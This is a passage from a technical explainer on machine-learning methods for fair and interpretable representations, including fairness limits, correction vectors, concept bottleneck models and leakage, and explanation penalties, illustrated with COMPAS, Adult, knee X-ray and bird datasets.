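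However, the limit is only an upper bound. With a limit of 0.10 on Adult, the measured information about gender ranged from 0.06 to 0.10, depending on how often the researchers updated the adversary. With a limit of 0.30 on the health records, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.28. The German results are less informative because decisions based on those representations were already nearly equal between the age groups, and raising the limit had no obvious effect. Han and colleagues also found the German data unreliable for such tests. Their models with no fairness method had an average gap of 12.2 percentage points between age groups, but the standard deviation over ten runs was 6.0.

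### Can a non-expert read the limit?

Song and colleagues describe their limits as "interpretable by non-expert users", but did not test this with users. Mutual information is hard to interpret even for someone who knows its definition. Suppose half of a bank's customers are women, and the bank could use either of two representations. One gives a hint about every customer's gender that is right 72% of the time. The other reveals the gender of one customer in seven with certainty and nothing about the gender of the rest. Both have a mutual information of about 0.10, so a limit slightly above that would allow either, though most customers would probably want to know which one the bank was using.

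Knobbout's limit of 60% accuracy for an adversary is easier to put into words, and it distinguishes these two representations. The best adversary is right 72% of the time with the first and 57% with the second, where it must guess for six customers in seven. The second therefore meets the limit, even though it fully exposes some customers. Whether a representation meets the limit also depends on the proportions of the groups. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so an adversary that always answers "man" would exceed 60% without looking at the representation.

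An accuracy limit also means little unless the developer says which adversary it applies to. In another of Knobbout's experiments, the task was to hide which handwritten digits were eights. Only a tenth of them were, so always answering "not an eight" gives 90% accuracy. Knobbout's method trains an encoder, freezes it, and can then train further encoders on its output to remove more information. After one encoder, a linear classifier reached 91%, only slightly above that baseline, but a small neural network reached 98%, compared with 99% on data with nothing hidden. After three encoders, the neural network still reached 93%. Knobbout designed the method to add encoders until the adversary's accuracy falls below a chosen limit, but the experiments used a fixed number of encoders, so they don't show how reliably it would meet a limit such as 60%.

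Song and colleagues' second estimate, C₂, also depends on an adversary and is a guaranteed upper bound only if that adversary is the best possible. Their other estimate, C₁, is the same divergence that a β-VAE penalizes. It is always an upper bound, but it counts all the information in the representation, not just information about gender. In the experiment with three kinds of unfairness, the limit on C₁ was 10. Information about a two-valued attribute can't exceed 0.69, so this limit guaranteed nothing about gender. Lowering it to 0.1 would have guaranteed that the representation concealed gender, but the representation could then have held almost no information about anything.

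Equal limits on mutual information can lead to quite different fairness gaps in later decisions. When Song and colleagues set all three limits to 0.1 and trained a classifier on the representation, its gaps on the three kinds of unfairness were 0.057, 0.123 and 0.026. An earlier method with fixed weights, trained separately for each kind, got smaller gaps on the kind it was trained for (0.029, 0.074 and 0.022) but larger ones on the other two. A developer who cares about only one kind, and has time to tune, may still do better with a weight.

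### A correction for each feature

The limit and the weight both produce a representation of unnamed numbers. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Learning via Correction Vectors*, keep the names by keeping the original features. Their network takes a record x and produces a list of corrections w, one for each feature. The representation is the sum:

z = x + w

For example, suppose a lender uses two features, the length of an applicant's credit history and the share of their accounts that were never delinquent. The average history is 100 months, with a standard deviation of 40, and the average share is 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The network works in standard deviations from the average, so an applicant with 120 months and 80% has x = (0.5, −1.0). If the network produces w = (0.3, 0.2), then z = (0.8, −0.8). In the original units this is 132 months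 and 82%, so the applicant receives a bonus of 12 months and two percentage points, though another applicant might receive a penalty.

Developers can convert many existing methods to this design without changing their losses. The last layer that produces the representation must have one output per feature, and the network then adds those outputs to the original record. Because the losses stay the same, someone must still choose the weight on fairness. The correction doesn't help with that choice, though it does help people read what the weight produced. In the experiments, an automated search chose the weight along with other settings, using 200 training runs.

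Cerrato and colleagues applied the design to a method for ranking people, once on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants and once on a bank's marketing records. All the scores below are better when higher:

| Data and measure | Ordinary version | Readable version |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, quality of the ranking | 0.475 | 0.527 |
| COMPAS, balance of groups near the top | 0.841 | 0.822 |
| COMPAS, equal accuracy for both groups | 0.927 | 0.940 |
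| Bank, quality of the ranking | 0.671 | 0.653 |
| Bank, balance of groups near the top | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| Bank, equal accuracy for both groups | 0.919 | 0.926 |

The differences on COMPAS were smaller than the variation between test samples, and the ranking of bank customers became slightly worse. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues, 2022), a longer paper by an overlapping group, converts four existing methods and compares the fairness of the original and converted versions over 15 test samples. The only statistically significant differences it reports were for a ranking method on law students' records, whose readable version was fairer by one measure and less fair by another. This suggests that the constraint does little harm on data of this kind, though it doesn't prove that the versions are equally good.

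### What the corrections reveal

In the shorter paper, the corrections on COMPAS look sensible. Black defendants had an average of 2.41 prior crimes on record and white defendants 1.58. The model lowered these averages to 2.21 and 1.49, which narrowed the gap by 12%.

The longer paper compares several models, and their corrections disagree about both size and direction. These are the average numbers of prior crimes before and after correction by three classifiers:

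| Model | White defendants | Black defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.85 | 2.56 | 0.70 |
| Reversible network | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Classifier trained against an adversary | 1.78 | 2.46 | 0.68 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.18 | 3.60 | 1.42 |

The reversible network almost removed the difference, while the variational autoencoder doubled it. Cerrato and colleagues still found the autoencoder's decisions fair overall. This is possible because the later layers, which turn the corrected record into a decision, can give prior crimes little weight or offset them with other features. Someone who read only the correction would probably expect the autoencoder to treat Black defendants worse.

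Some corrections produced values that make no sense in the original units. On the Adult data, the average capital gains of the two gender groups were $610 and $1,293. The classifier trained against an adversary changed them to −$1,873 and −$404. The dimension is still labeled as capital gains, but it is no longer clear what its values mean.

Cerrato and colleagues suspect that the layers after the correction are responsible, because the two ranking models with only one such layer gave more intuitive results. On the law students' records, one of these models reduced the difference in admission test scores between ethnic groups from 8.8 points to 2.2. On COMPAS, however, one model left the difference in prior crimes at 0.70 and the other only reduced it to 0.69, which doesn't support the researchers' claim that both models clearly close the gaps on every dataset. They suggest limiting the size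 of the corrections in future work, and rejecting models whose corrections look excessive, a check that a developer could make on a correction vector but not on ten unnamed numbers.

The lender's applicant can now see a bonus of 12 months but still doesn't know why the network gave 12 and not 5. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that the network producing the correction and the network using it are both black boxes. The design also needs features that people can already read. Every pixel of a photograph could get its own correction, but a list of thousands would explain very little. The longer paper leaves out images and text, and trains its reversible network only on continuous features because it is unclear how such a network treats categories.

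The corrections may also hide less of the protected attribute than they seem to. The longer paper tests how well new classifiers can recover the attribute from the corrected records, using both accuracy and AUC. For two groups, AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Measured by AUC, the corrected records hid the attribute only very slightly better than the original data did, and existing methods did about as badly. Earlier studies had mostly reported accuracy. The AUC results are another reason for caution about a 60% accuracy limit, because a classifier can rank people by their likely gender even when its yes-or-no guesses are hardly better than always naming the larger group.

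European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a correction vector may satisfy this, but they leave the question to further legal analysis. They also recognise that a visible penalty for members of one group could conflict with anti-discrimination rights, and that changing someone's number of prior crimes might amount to rewriting their personal history. The shorter paper replies that all fair representations alter people's data, usually in ways that nobody can read. This is a good argument for showing the correction, since an applicant can at least dispute a penalty of 12 months if they can see it, but it doesn't settle whether the correction is lawful.

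### Changing the trade-off after training

With all these methods, a user who wants a different balance between fairness and accuracy usually has to retrain the model. Some newer methods avoid this. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) lets the user limit the difference between two groups' approval rates after training. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, and the lender sets a limit of five percentage points. The method raises the score that men need and lowers the score that women need until the difference is five points. It finds these cutoffs with a quick search, without changing the trained model.

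Adjusting cutoffs is an older idea that often loses more accuracy than training for fairness from the start. Sakata and Fukuchi reduce this loss by changing the representation. During training, they gather borderline cases near the cutoff for the strictest limit, so that relaxing the limit a little recovers as much accuracy as possible. They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of face photographs, and scored each method across its range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Theirs scored higher than two other adjustable methods on all four datasets. On Adult and one of the photograph sets, it also scored higher than two methods that need retraining, but one of those did better on COMPAS and the other photograph set.

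A limit of five percentage points on approval rates is probably easier to understand than a limit on mutual information. But it applies to only one decision, and a company that received the representation might still recover gender from it. The method works only for two groups and yes-or-no decisions, and the lender must know each applicant's gender to choose the cutoff. The developer also has to choose a loss weight for training, which sets how strongly to gather borderline cases relative to predicting accurately, although the person who later sets the limit never sees that weight.

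*Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) presents Cofair, a method that lets the operator of a recommendation system switch between five levels of fairness without retraining. Cofair trains one shared network and a small additional network for each level. In tests on film and music recommendations with gender as the protected attribute, it needed about a fifth as many passes through the data as methods that train a separate model for each level, but each pass took about twice as long as with the fastest of those methods.

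The levels are ranks and don't correspond to stated amounts. In one set of tests, the difference between the recommendations for men and women was 0.271 at level 1, then 0.251, 0.233, 0.202 and 0.189 at levels 2 to 5. The step from level 3 to level 4 reduced the difference more than twice as much as the step from 4 to 5. Recommendation quality fell by about 5% from level 1 to level 5 but rose slightly between levels 3 and 4. An operator who knows only that level 4 is fairer than level 3 could not have predicted the uneven steps or the rise in quality.

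Chen, Chen and Zhao also argue that a higher level never makes the system less fair to any individual user. They add a penalty for every user whose fairness gets worse between levels, and their proof assumes that minimizing the total loss removes all such cases. But the penalty is one term in a weighted sum, so training can still make the system less fair to some users at a higher level if this lowers the other terms enough.

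Control after training makes a changed decision easier to explain. With Sakata and Fukuchi's method, each applicant's score stays the same when the limit changes, so a changed decision can't be due to a new random seed, as it can after retraining. If a woman is refused under a limit of ten points and approved under a limit of five, the lender can tell her that the lower cutoff fully explains the difference. The lender still can't explain her score from the representation, because its dimensions have no names. Changes are harder to explain with Cofair, because each level uses a different small network and alters the user's whole representation. The operator can compare the two lists of films but can't see what information about the user the system stopped using. Neither paper tested whether people could predict what a new setting would do.

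## Layers of human-named concepts

Correction vectors are little help with photographs because their entries are named after the columns of the original record. A concept bottleneck model uses names that people supply instead. The developer lists concepts that experts already use, collects a label for each one on every training image, and trains one layer of the network so that each unit matches one concept. Later layers receive only that layer's output.

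### From X-ray to concepts to grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the idea to 36,369 knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3 for the severity of osteoarthritis. Radiologists had also rated ten features of each knee, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model works in two steps:

1. An image network g turns the X-ray x into ten numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each concept.
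2. A small network f turns those ten numbers into a grade, ŷ = f(ĉ).

Suppose the model gives a grade of 2.2 and a high value for bone spurs. A radiologist sees that the apparent spur is only an image artefact and sets that value to zero. The second network then runs again on the edited list and gives, say, 1.4. This correction is called an intervention, and it works because the second network computes the grade only from the list. A network that predicted both the concepts and the grade directly from the image could display the same ten ratings, but editing one of them would not change the grade.

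The researchers also built a model to recognise 200 species of bird from 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the grade from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the concept values that g produces.
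- Joint training fits both parts at once.

Joint training needs a loss weight:

L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ·Σ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The sum has one term for each concept j. The model becomes an ordinary network as λ approaches zero, and joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit.

The table shows the original results on new images. The knee errors are root mean square errors on the scale from 0 to 3.

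| Training | Error in knee grade | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (with a probe) |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy, though joint training recovered most of what was lost. Reading attributes from the concept layer was much more accurate than probing the ordinary network for them.

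To test corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true values in the data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model was the most accurate, because its second part had learned from true values. No radiologist took part, and the researchers say that showing a benefit to radiologists would require careful human studies.

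The researchers chose λ by search, using 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. When they tried 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. Corrections did not help the joint bird model either, until the researchers changed the inputs to f from raw scores to probabilities. Corrections then worked better with λ still at 0.01, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. A developer therefore could not tell from the value of λ whether the model would respond sensibly to a correction.

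### How a correct concept can carry the label

Two equally common bird species might both have black wings and match on every other concept in the list. A predictor given only the true concepts can identify the right species at most half the time, and its label loss is at least 0.69. But the black-wings unit might output 0.97 for every bird of the first species and 0.93 for every bird of the second. A person would correctly read both numbers as "yes", so the unit's accuracy is 100%, yet the second network can use a cutoff of 0.95 to identify the species correctly every time.

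This is leakage, where a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Joint training encourages it. If the unit gave 0.97 for both species, its concept loss would be 0.030. Lowering the output to 0.93 for the second species raises the average concept loss to 0.052, but the label loss falls from 0.69 to almost zero. The total loss therefore falls unless λ is above about 33. Even a very large λ may not prevent leakage, because the two outputs can be closer together. With outputs of 0.97 and 0.969, λ would have to exceed 1,300 to prevent this, provided the second network could still tell them apart.

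Leakage can also make an accurate correction cause a wrong prediction. Suppose a bird of the second species has black wings, and a user confirms this by changing the value from 0.93 to 1. The value is now above the cutoff, so the prediction switches from the right species to the wrong one.

The information can also be spread over several units. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier that gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. Both animals have both features, but comparing the two probabilities shows which animal it is.

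### Leakage in trained models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. If a unit for bone spurs carried only the bone-spur rating, the model should do about as well as a predictor given the true rating. Across the ten concepts, predictors given the true rating had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, while the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. The best of these joint models was almost as accurate as the joint model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42, so its single unit carried nearly all the information that the full layer did. The joint models used λ = 1, the value that Koh and colleagues had selected. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors between 0.56 and 0.79, close to those of the predictors given the true rating.

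Sequential training can also leak, even though the concept network never receives the final label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones through two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a predictor given only those values would have to guess. The sequential model was still right 69% of the time.

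This happens because the units output probabilities, and even a low probability can vary from image to image. The output of the "is a four" unit correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images differed. That direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd with 86% accuracy. Training did not reward the concept network for encoding the answer, but its outputs contained enough information about each digit's shape for the second network to use.

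Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In an artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues made the label "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true. They trained a joint model with units for only two of the facts. A predictor given the true values of those two had an AUC of 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the missing fact with an AUC of about 0.75. A third, unlabelled unit did not solve this. It did not consistently learn the missing fact, and it sometimes held information about the two named ones.

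In these trained models, one of the two named facts also seemed more important than it was in the rule that generated the labels.

### How leakage varies with the weight

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ add about the label y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

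Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. For the two black-winged species, this uncertainty is 0.69 given the true concepts and zero given the unit's exact output as well, so the leakage is 0.69. To estimate leakage, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then compare their losses.

They first tested the estimator on artificial data with controlled leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell as they should, though some were negative, which is impossible for actual leakage. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, the estimated leakage fell as λ rose. A developer can therefore expect a larger weight to reduce leakage, but can't tell from the weight how much will remain. The experiment with odd and even digits suggests that some may remain at any weight, since joint training approaches sequential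 training as λ grows.

The model's design matters too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more information each predicted concept carries about the label than its true value does. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052. The concept embedding model and the probabilistic version, which can represent a concept with a list of numbers instead of a single one, scored higher, at 0.098 and 0.108. Each design had only one training run, so the difference between these two may be chance.

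An energy-based design had the lowest leakage score, 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The second part of the model therefore does not need information hidden in the concept units. A developer who chose a design by leakage score alone would have picked the one whose predictions depended least on its concepts.

### Hard concepts

The most direct remedy is to pass only a 0 or a 1 to the second network. These values are called hard concepts, and probabilities are called soft concepts. With hard concepts, 0.93 and 0.97 both become 1, so the second network can't distinguish the two species.

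This reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) trained both versions on several image datasets. Accuracy fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on the birds, from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The drop was small in these tests, but it can be much larger when the list omits important concepts.

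Havasi and colleagues attribute part of this drawback to the fact that most models predict each concept separately. Such a model may give reasonable probabilities to "fur" and "scales" without representing that an animal rarely has both. They propose predicting the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones.

Park's alternative is to sort images into hidden classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts. For example, suppose a photograph of a person is equally likely to belong to a "dressed-up" class or a "casual" one. (These labels are only for illustration, since training does not name the classes.) Earrings and necklaces each have a probability of 80% in the first class and 20% in the second, so the model's initial probability of a necklace is 50%. If a user confirms that the person is wearing earrings, the probability of the dressed-up class rises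 to 80%, and the model can calculate the new probability of a necklace exactly, as 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

This model reached 72.4% on the birds, more than the ordinary soft version, and Park reports that it showed no leakage in tests. Its training loss has two weights, one on concept accuracy and one on how well the second part predicts the label from the true concepts. The developer still has to set both weights, but a user can correct the earrings without changing either.

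Using hard (yes-or-no) concepts does not fully guarantee that each concept carries only the information its name describes. Mahinpei and colleagues made meaningless yes-or-no concepts by cutting the space of images at random, and found that even a modest number of them captured more about handwritten digits than expected. A long enough list of yes-or-no answers can identify an image even if the questions are meaningless.

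### Side channels and concept whitening

If the named concepts leave out information the task needs, a developer can add separate units for it. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units alongside the named ones. The language model Steerling-8B, by Madsen and colleagues, also has both known and unknown concepts. The drawback is that part of the prediction then depends on units that nobody has named.

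Havasi and colleagues let the user avoid this drawback by making predictions with the same model but without the side channel. To do this, a small extra network can estimate the unlabelled units from the named concepts alone. They also define a completeness score, which is the information that the named concepts give about the label divided by the information that the concepts and the image give together. If these are 1.5 and 2, the score is 0.75, so the named concepts supply three-quarters of the relevant information. This score is easier to understand than λ because it describes the model's input rather than the training formula.

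Concept whitening, a method from 2020, replaces the penalty with a constraint. It uses a layer that makes the latent dimensions uncorrelated, then rotates them so that examples of each chosen concept score as high as possible along one dimension. The labelled examples determine the rotation, whereas nothing in the disc pictures favoured one rotation over another. The developer doesn't need a weight to balance decorrelation against accuracy.

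Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening on a model that judged whether a digit was less than four. They assigned one dimension to "is a one" and another to "is a two", and left the remaining dimensions free to capture "is a three". The dimensions were uncorrelated, as intended, and passed the method's own tests of purity, but a classifier could still predict any of the three concepts from any of the dimensions.

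One explanation is that uncorrelated numbers can still be dependent. If u is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, then u and u² have zero correlation, although u determines u². The purity tests also used a single summary number for each dimension, while the rest of the network received much more detailed activity. The model met a constraint that did not capture what a user would want from a pure concept. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimizing the mutual information between dimensions, which would catch this kind of dependence, but they limit this advice to concepts that are independent in reality. Many concepts are not independent. For example, a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat.

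### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects to these remedies mainly because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list omits scales, a model that uses only the named concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. The paper therefore argues for "benign" leakage, in which the extra information should make up for the missing concepts and be stored where correcting a named concept does not overwrite it.

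Experiments strongly support the argument on accuracy. With only 22 of the bird attributes, an independently trained model classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 attributes and 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3%. Models with large side channels often fail to respond to corrections, so this one was also trained to reduce the label loss computed after replacing every named concept with its true value. With a weight of 5 on that loss term, corrections improved the model's predictions, and its named concepts were about as accurate as the independently trained model's.

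Here a loss weight produces something a user would value. The term measures whether the model answers correctly after a correction, which is the behaviour the user wants. It can have a strong effect even without a concept loss. When Espinosa Zarlenga applied it to an ordinary network, corrections to 22 chosen units started to work, and those units also came to follow the concepts fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81.

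Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that nobody has shown in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable. On average, the leaky and independent models shared 4.3 of the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species. Two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.5. Without the extra loss term, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

However, comparing the five largest weights leaves out most of the 500 unlabelled units, whose smaller weights can add up to a large effect. The side channel must matter, since the model was about 26 percentage points more accurate than one without it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list gives only a partial explanation in any model. Such a list does only partly explain what makes a bird a crow, but if a model uses only hard, named concepts, the list fully determines its prediction. The difference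 would matter to a loan applicant who was refused despite having the same named scores as someone the lender approved. The leaky model is probably better for a birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species and a chance to correct mistakes.

### What a concept's name guarantees

A bottleneck without a side channel guarantees that the prediction passes through the named units, but not that each unit represents the concept it is named after. Each unit is trained only to match its concept's labels on the training images, and several different rules may fit those labels equally well.

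The original attribute labels in the bird data were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings. The label "has black wings" then depends only on the species. A unit could therefore predict every label correctly from features that identify the species, such as the beak, without detecting wing colour. It would then mislabel a crow with white wings as having black ones.

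Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which parts of a photograph affected each concept. The "wing pattern" unit depended on the whole bird, and the "leg colour" unit did not depend on the leg. Both the joint and the independent models had this problem, so removing the incentive for leakage did not fix it. They caution that existing saliency methods may not be suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps are only suggestive.

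Another experiment was more favourable to the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and then switched the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 63% of test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Species that shared an attribute appeared on different backgrounds, so the background was a poor predictor of the attribute, and the bottleneck models still got only about 7% of the attributes wrong.

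The variety of the training data therefore helps determine what a unit means. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) make this point theoretically in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. If each concept corresponds to a direction in some underlying representation, under mild assumptions n + 2 suitably different datasets are enough to recover n concepts, apart from shifts and changes of scale. For the wing unit, a developer could collect photographs in which wing colour varies within a species, or add a loss term that penalizes the unit for depending on other parts of the image.

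## Putting the explanation in the loss

A loss term that penalizes a wing unit for depending on the rest of the photograph is an explanation penalty. During training, the developer computes an explanation of the model's prediction, compares it with one that a person supplies, and adds the disagreement to the loss:

L = prediction loss + λ·(disagreement between the two explanations)

This is still a weighted sum, and somebody has to choose λ, but the second term is now a requirement that a person can put into words, such as "the wing unit should depend only on the wing". Some of the best evidence in favour of loss weights comes from explanation penalties, including a study in which people found a task easier with the penalized model.

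### One photograph with a coloured patch

In a public collection of skin photographs, about half of the harmless lesions have a colourful patch beside them, and none of the cancers do. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) found that an ordinary network learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Such a network could miss a cancer with a patch beside it.

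Suppose a model adds up points in favour of "harmless" and converts the total into a probability, with a total of 0 meaning 50%. An explanation method reports how many points came from the lesion and how many from the patch. A person supplies the target that the patch should contribute 0. For one photograph of a harmless lesion, two possible models compare as follows:

| | Model that uses the patch | Model that uses only the lesion |
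|---|---|---|
| Points from the lesion | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Points from the patch | 2.0 | 0 |
| Probability of "harmless" | 92% | 77% |
| Prediction loss | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Disagreement with the target | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total loss at λ = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Total loss at λ = 1 | 2.08 | 0.26 |

Without a penalty, training selects the model that uses the patch. With any λ above about 0.09, it selects the other model, so weights of 0.1 and 10 give the same result here. For a cancer with a patch beside it, the lesion might contribute −1 point and the patch 2, which gives a 73% probability of "harmless". Without the patch's points, the probability is 27%.

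### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient as the explanation. It measures how fast the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and the penalty is

λ·Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

where x_nd is input d of example n, ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k, and A_nd is 1 for a marked input and 0 for any other. The outer sum covers all examples and inputs. The researchers penalized irrelevant inputs instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

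They tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reached on normal digits. In another experiment, they combined measurements of tumours with irrelevant measurements of iris flowers. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but hardly affected a network trained with the penalty.

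Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over a hard constraint. People make mistakes when they mark inputs, and a penalty still lets the model use a wrongly marked input if doing so helps enough. This is a good reason to prefer a weight to a stated limit, and it fits Ramirez and colleagues' view that weights suit negotiable preferences.

They also give a rule for choosing λ. The usual method, picking the value with the best accuracy on held-back data, fails here because the held-back pictures contain the same misleading squares. They recommend raising λ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about equal in size. In their test, this range gave the highest accuracy, and being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. A much larger λ reduced the network to random guessing. The rule also accounts for the penalty's scale. Their usual λ was 1,000 because the penalty was numerically small.

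An intermediate weight can produce a compromise the user didn't want. Ross and colleagues made small coloured pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. An ordinary network always learned the corner rule. As they increased λ on the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule, but over a wide range of weights it mixed the two. A user who wanted the network to ignore the corners would have had to check its explanations to see whether λ was high enough.

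The same penalty can help when nobody knows which inputs are misleading. The researchers trained one model, marked the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained another. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy. The existence of many equally good models makes explanations hard to trust, but with this method an expert can compare several accurate models that rely on different inputs and pick the most sensible one.

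### Choosing what to ask for

Input gradients score each input separately, and a single pixel of a patch means little. Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition, which splits the network's final score into the contribution from a chosen group of inputs and the contribution from everything else. They found the patches automatically by looking for regions whose colour differed from skin, and penalized any contribution from those regions.

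On test photographs without patches, the network's AUC for telling cancers from harmless lesions rose from 0.87 to 0.89. On all the test photographs, it rose from 0.93 to 0.94. These gains are small, and leaving the photographs with patches out of training gave 0.88 and 0.93. The researchers also checked the network with a different explanation method from the one in the loss, and the patches were less important in its heatmaps than before.

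The gains were larger on film reviews with misleading words added. In one version, "she" appeared only in positive reviews and "he" only in negative ones. On unbiased test sentences containing these pronouns, the penalty raised accuracy from 64% to 78%.

Their experiment on the COMPAS records shows how hard it can be to choose the right target. They measured how often a model recommended prison for people who did not reoffend within two years:

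| Model | Black defendants | White defendants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 22% | 67.8% |
| Race removed from the data | 44% | 23% | 68.5% |
| Explanation penalty | 39% | 20% | 68.8% |

The penalty in the last row encouraged the model to give more importance to race, so that it could learn how the other features differ between the two groups. Age, for example, has a different distribution among Black defendants. Most people who wanted a fairer model would probably have asked the model to give race no importance. An explanation penalty lets users make a request they understand, but they may not foresee its effects. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased target explanations will produce a wrong and biased model.

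### Agreement with biological knowledge

Genomics researchers often know something about which genes work together. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) used this knowledge in models of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, by adding a penalty to the loss that favoured similar importance scores for genes connected in a known network. With the penalty, members of 155 known gene sets appeared among the model's most important genes more often than chance would explain, and several of these sets are associated with leukaemia. Without it, this was true of only two sets, neither of them related to the disease.

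This comparison may overstate the penalty's benefit. Spreading importance across connected genes tends to bring whole groups of related genes to the top of the list, regardless of what the model has learned about the disease. Better predictions are stronger evidence, and the 2019 review *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* reports that adding the network data improved predictions of how the leukaemia responds to drugs.

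In a 2019 UCLA thesis, Zijun Zhang varied the weight. Zhang's system searched for network designs that were accurate and whose learned parameters resembled expert knowledge about genomic sequences. With a weight between 0.001 and 1 on this resemblance, the networks kept their accuracy and became much more interpretable. Smaller weights made them less interpretable, and weights above 1 reduced accuracy. With a range this wide, a poor first guess can still work, but the developer has to find the range's limits.

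### Penalizing explanations that fit badly

All these penalties need someone to say what the explanation should contain. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalize a model for being hard to explain, whatever the content of the explanation. Their method, ExpO, is designed for post-hoc tools such as LIME. For each training example, it does the following:

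1. Choose random points close to the example.
2. Compute the model's prediction at each point.
3. Fit the best linear model to those predictions.
4. Add the average squared error of this fit to the loss, multiplied by a weight.

Suppose the lender's model predicts a default risk of 30%, 20% and 10% for an applicant with 110, 120 and 130 months of credit history. A straight line fits these predictions exactly, so the penalty is zero. If the predictions are 30%, 10% and 30%, the best line is flat at about 23%. From a linear explanation, the applicant would conclude that the length of their credit history makes no difference, when a change of ten months in either direction from 120 triples the predicted risk. The average squared error is 0.009, and training can reduce it only by making the predictions closer to linear around this applicant.

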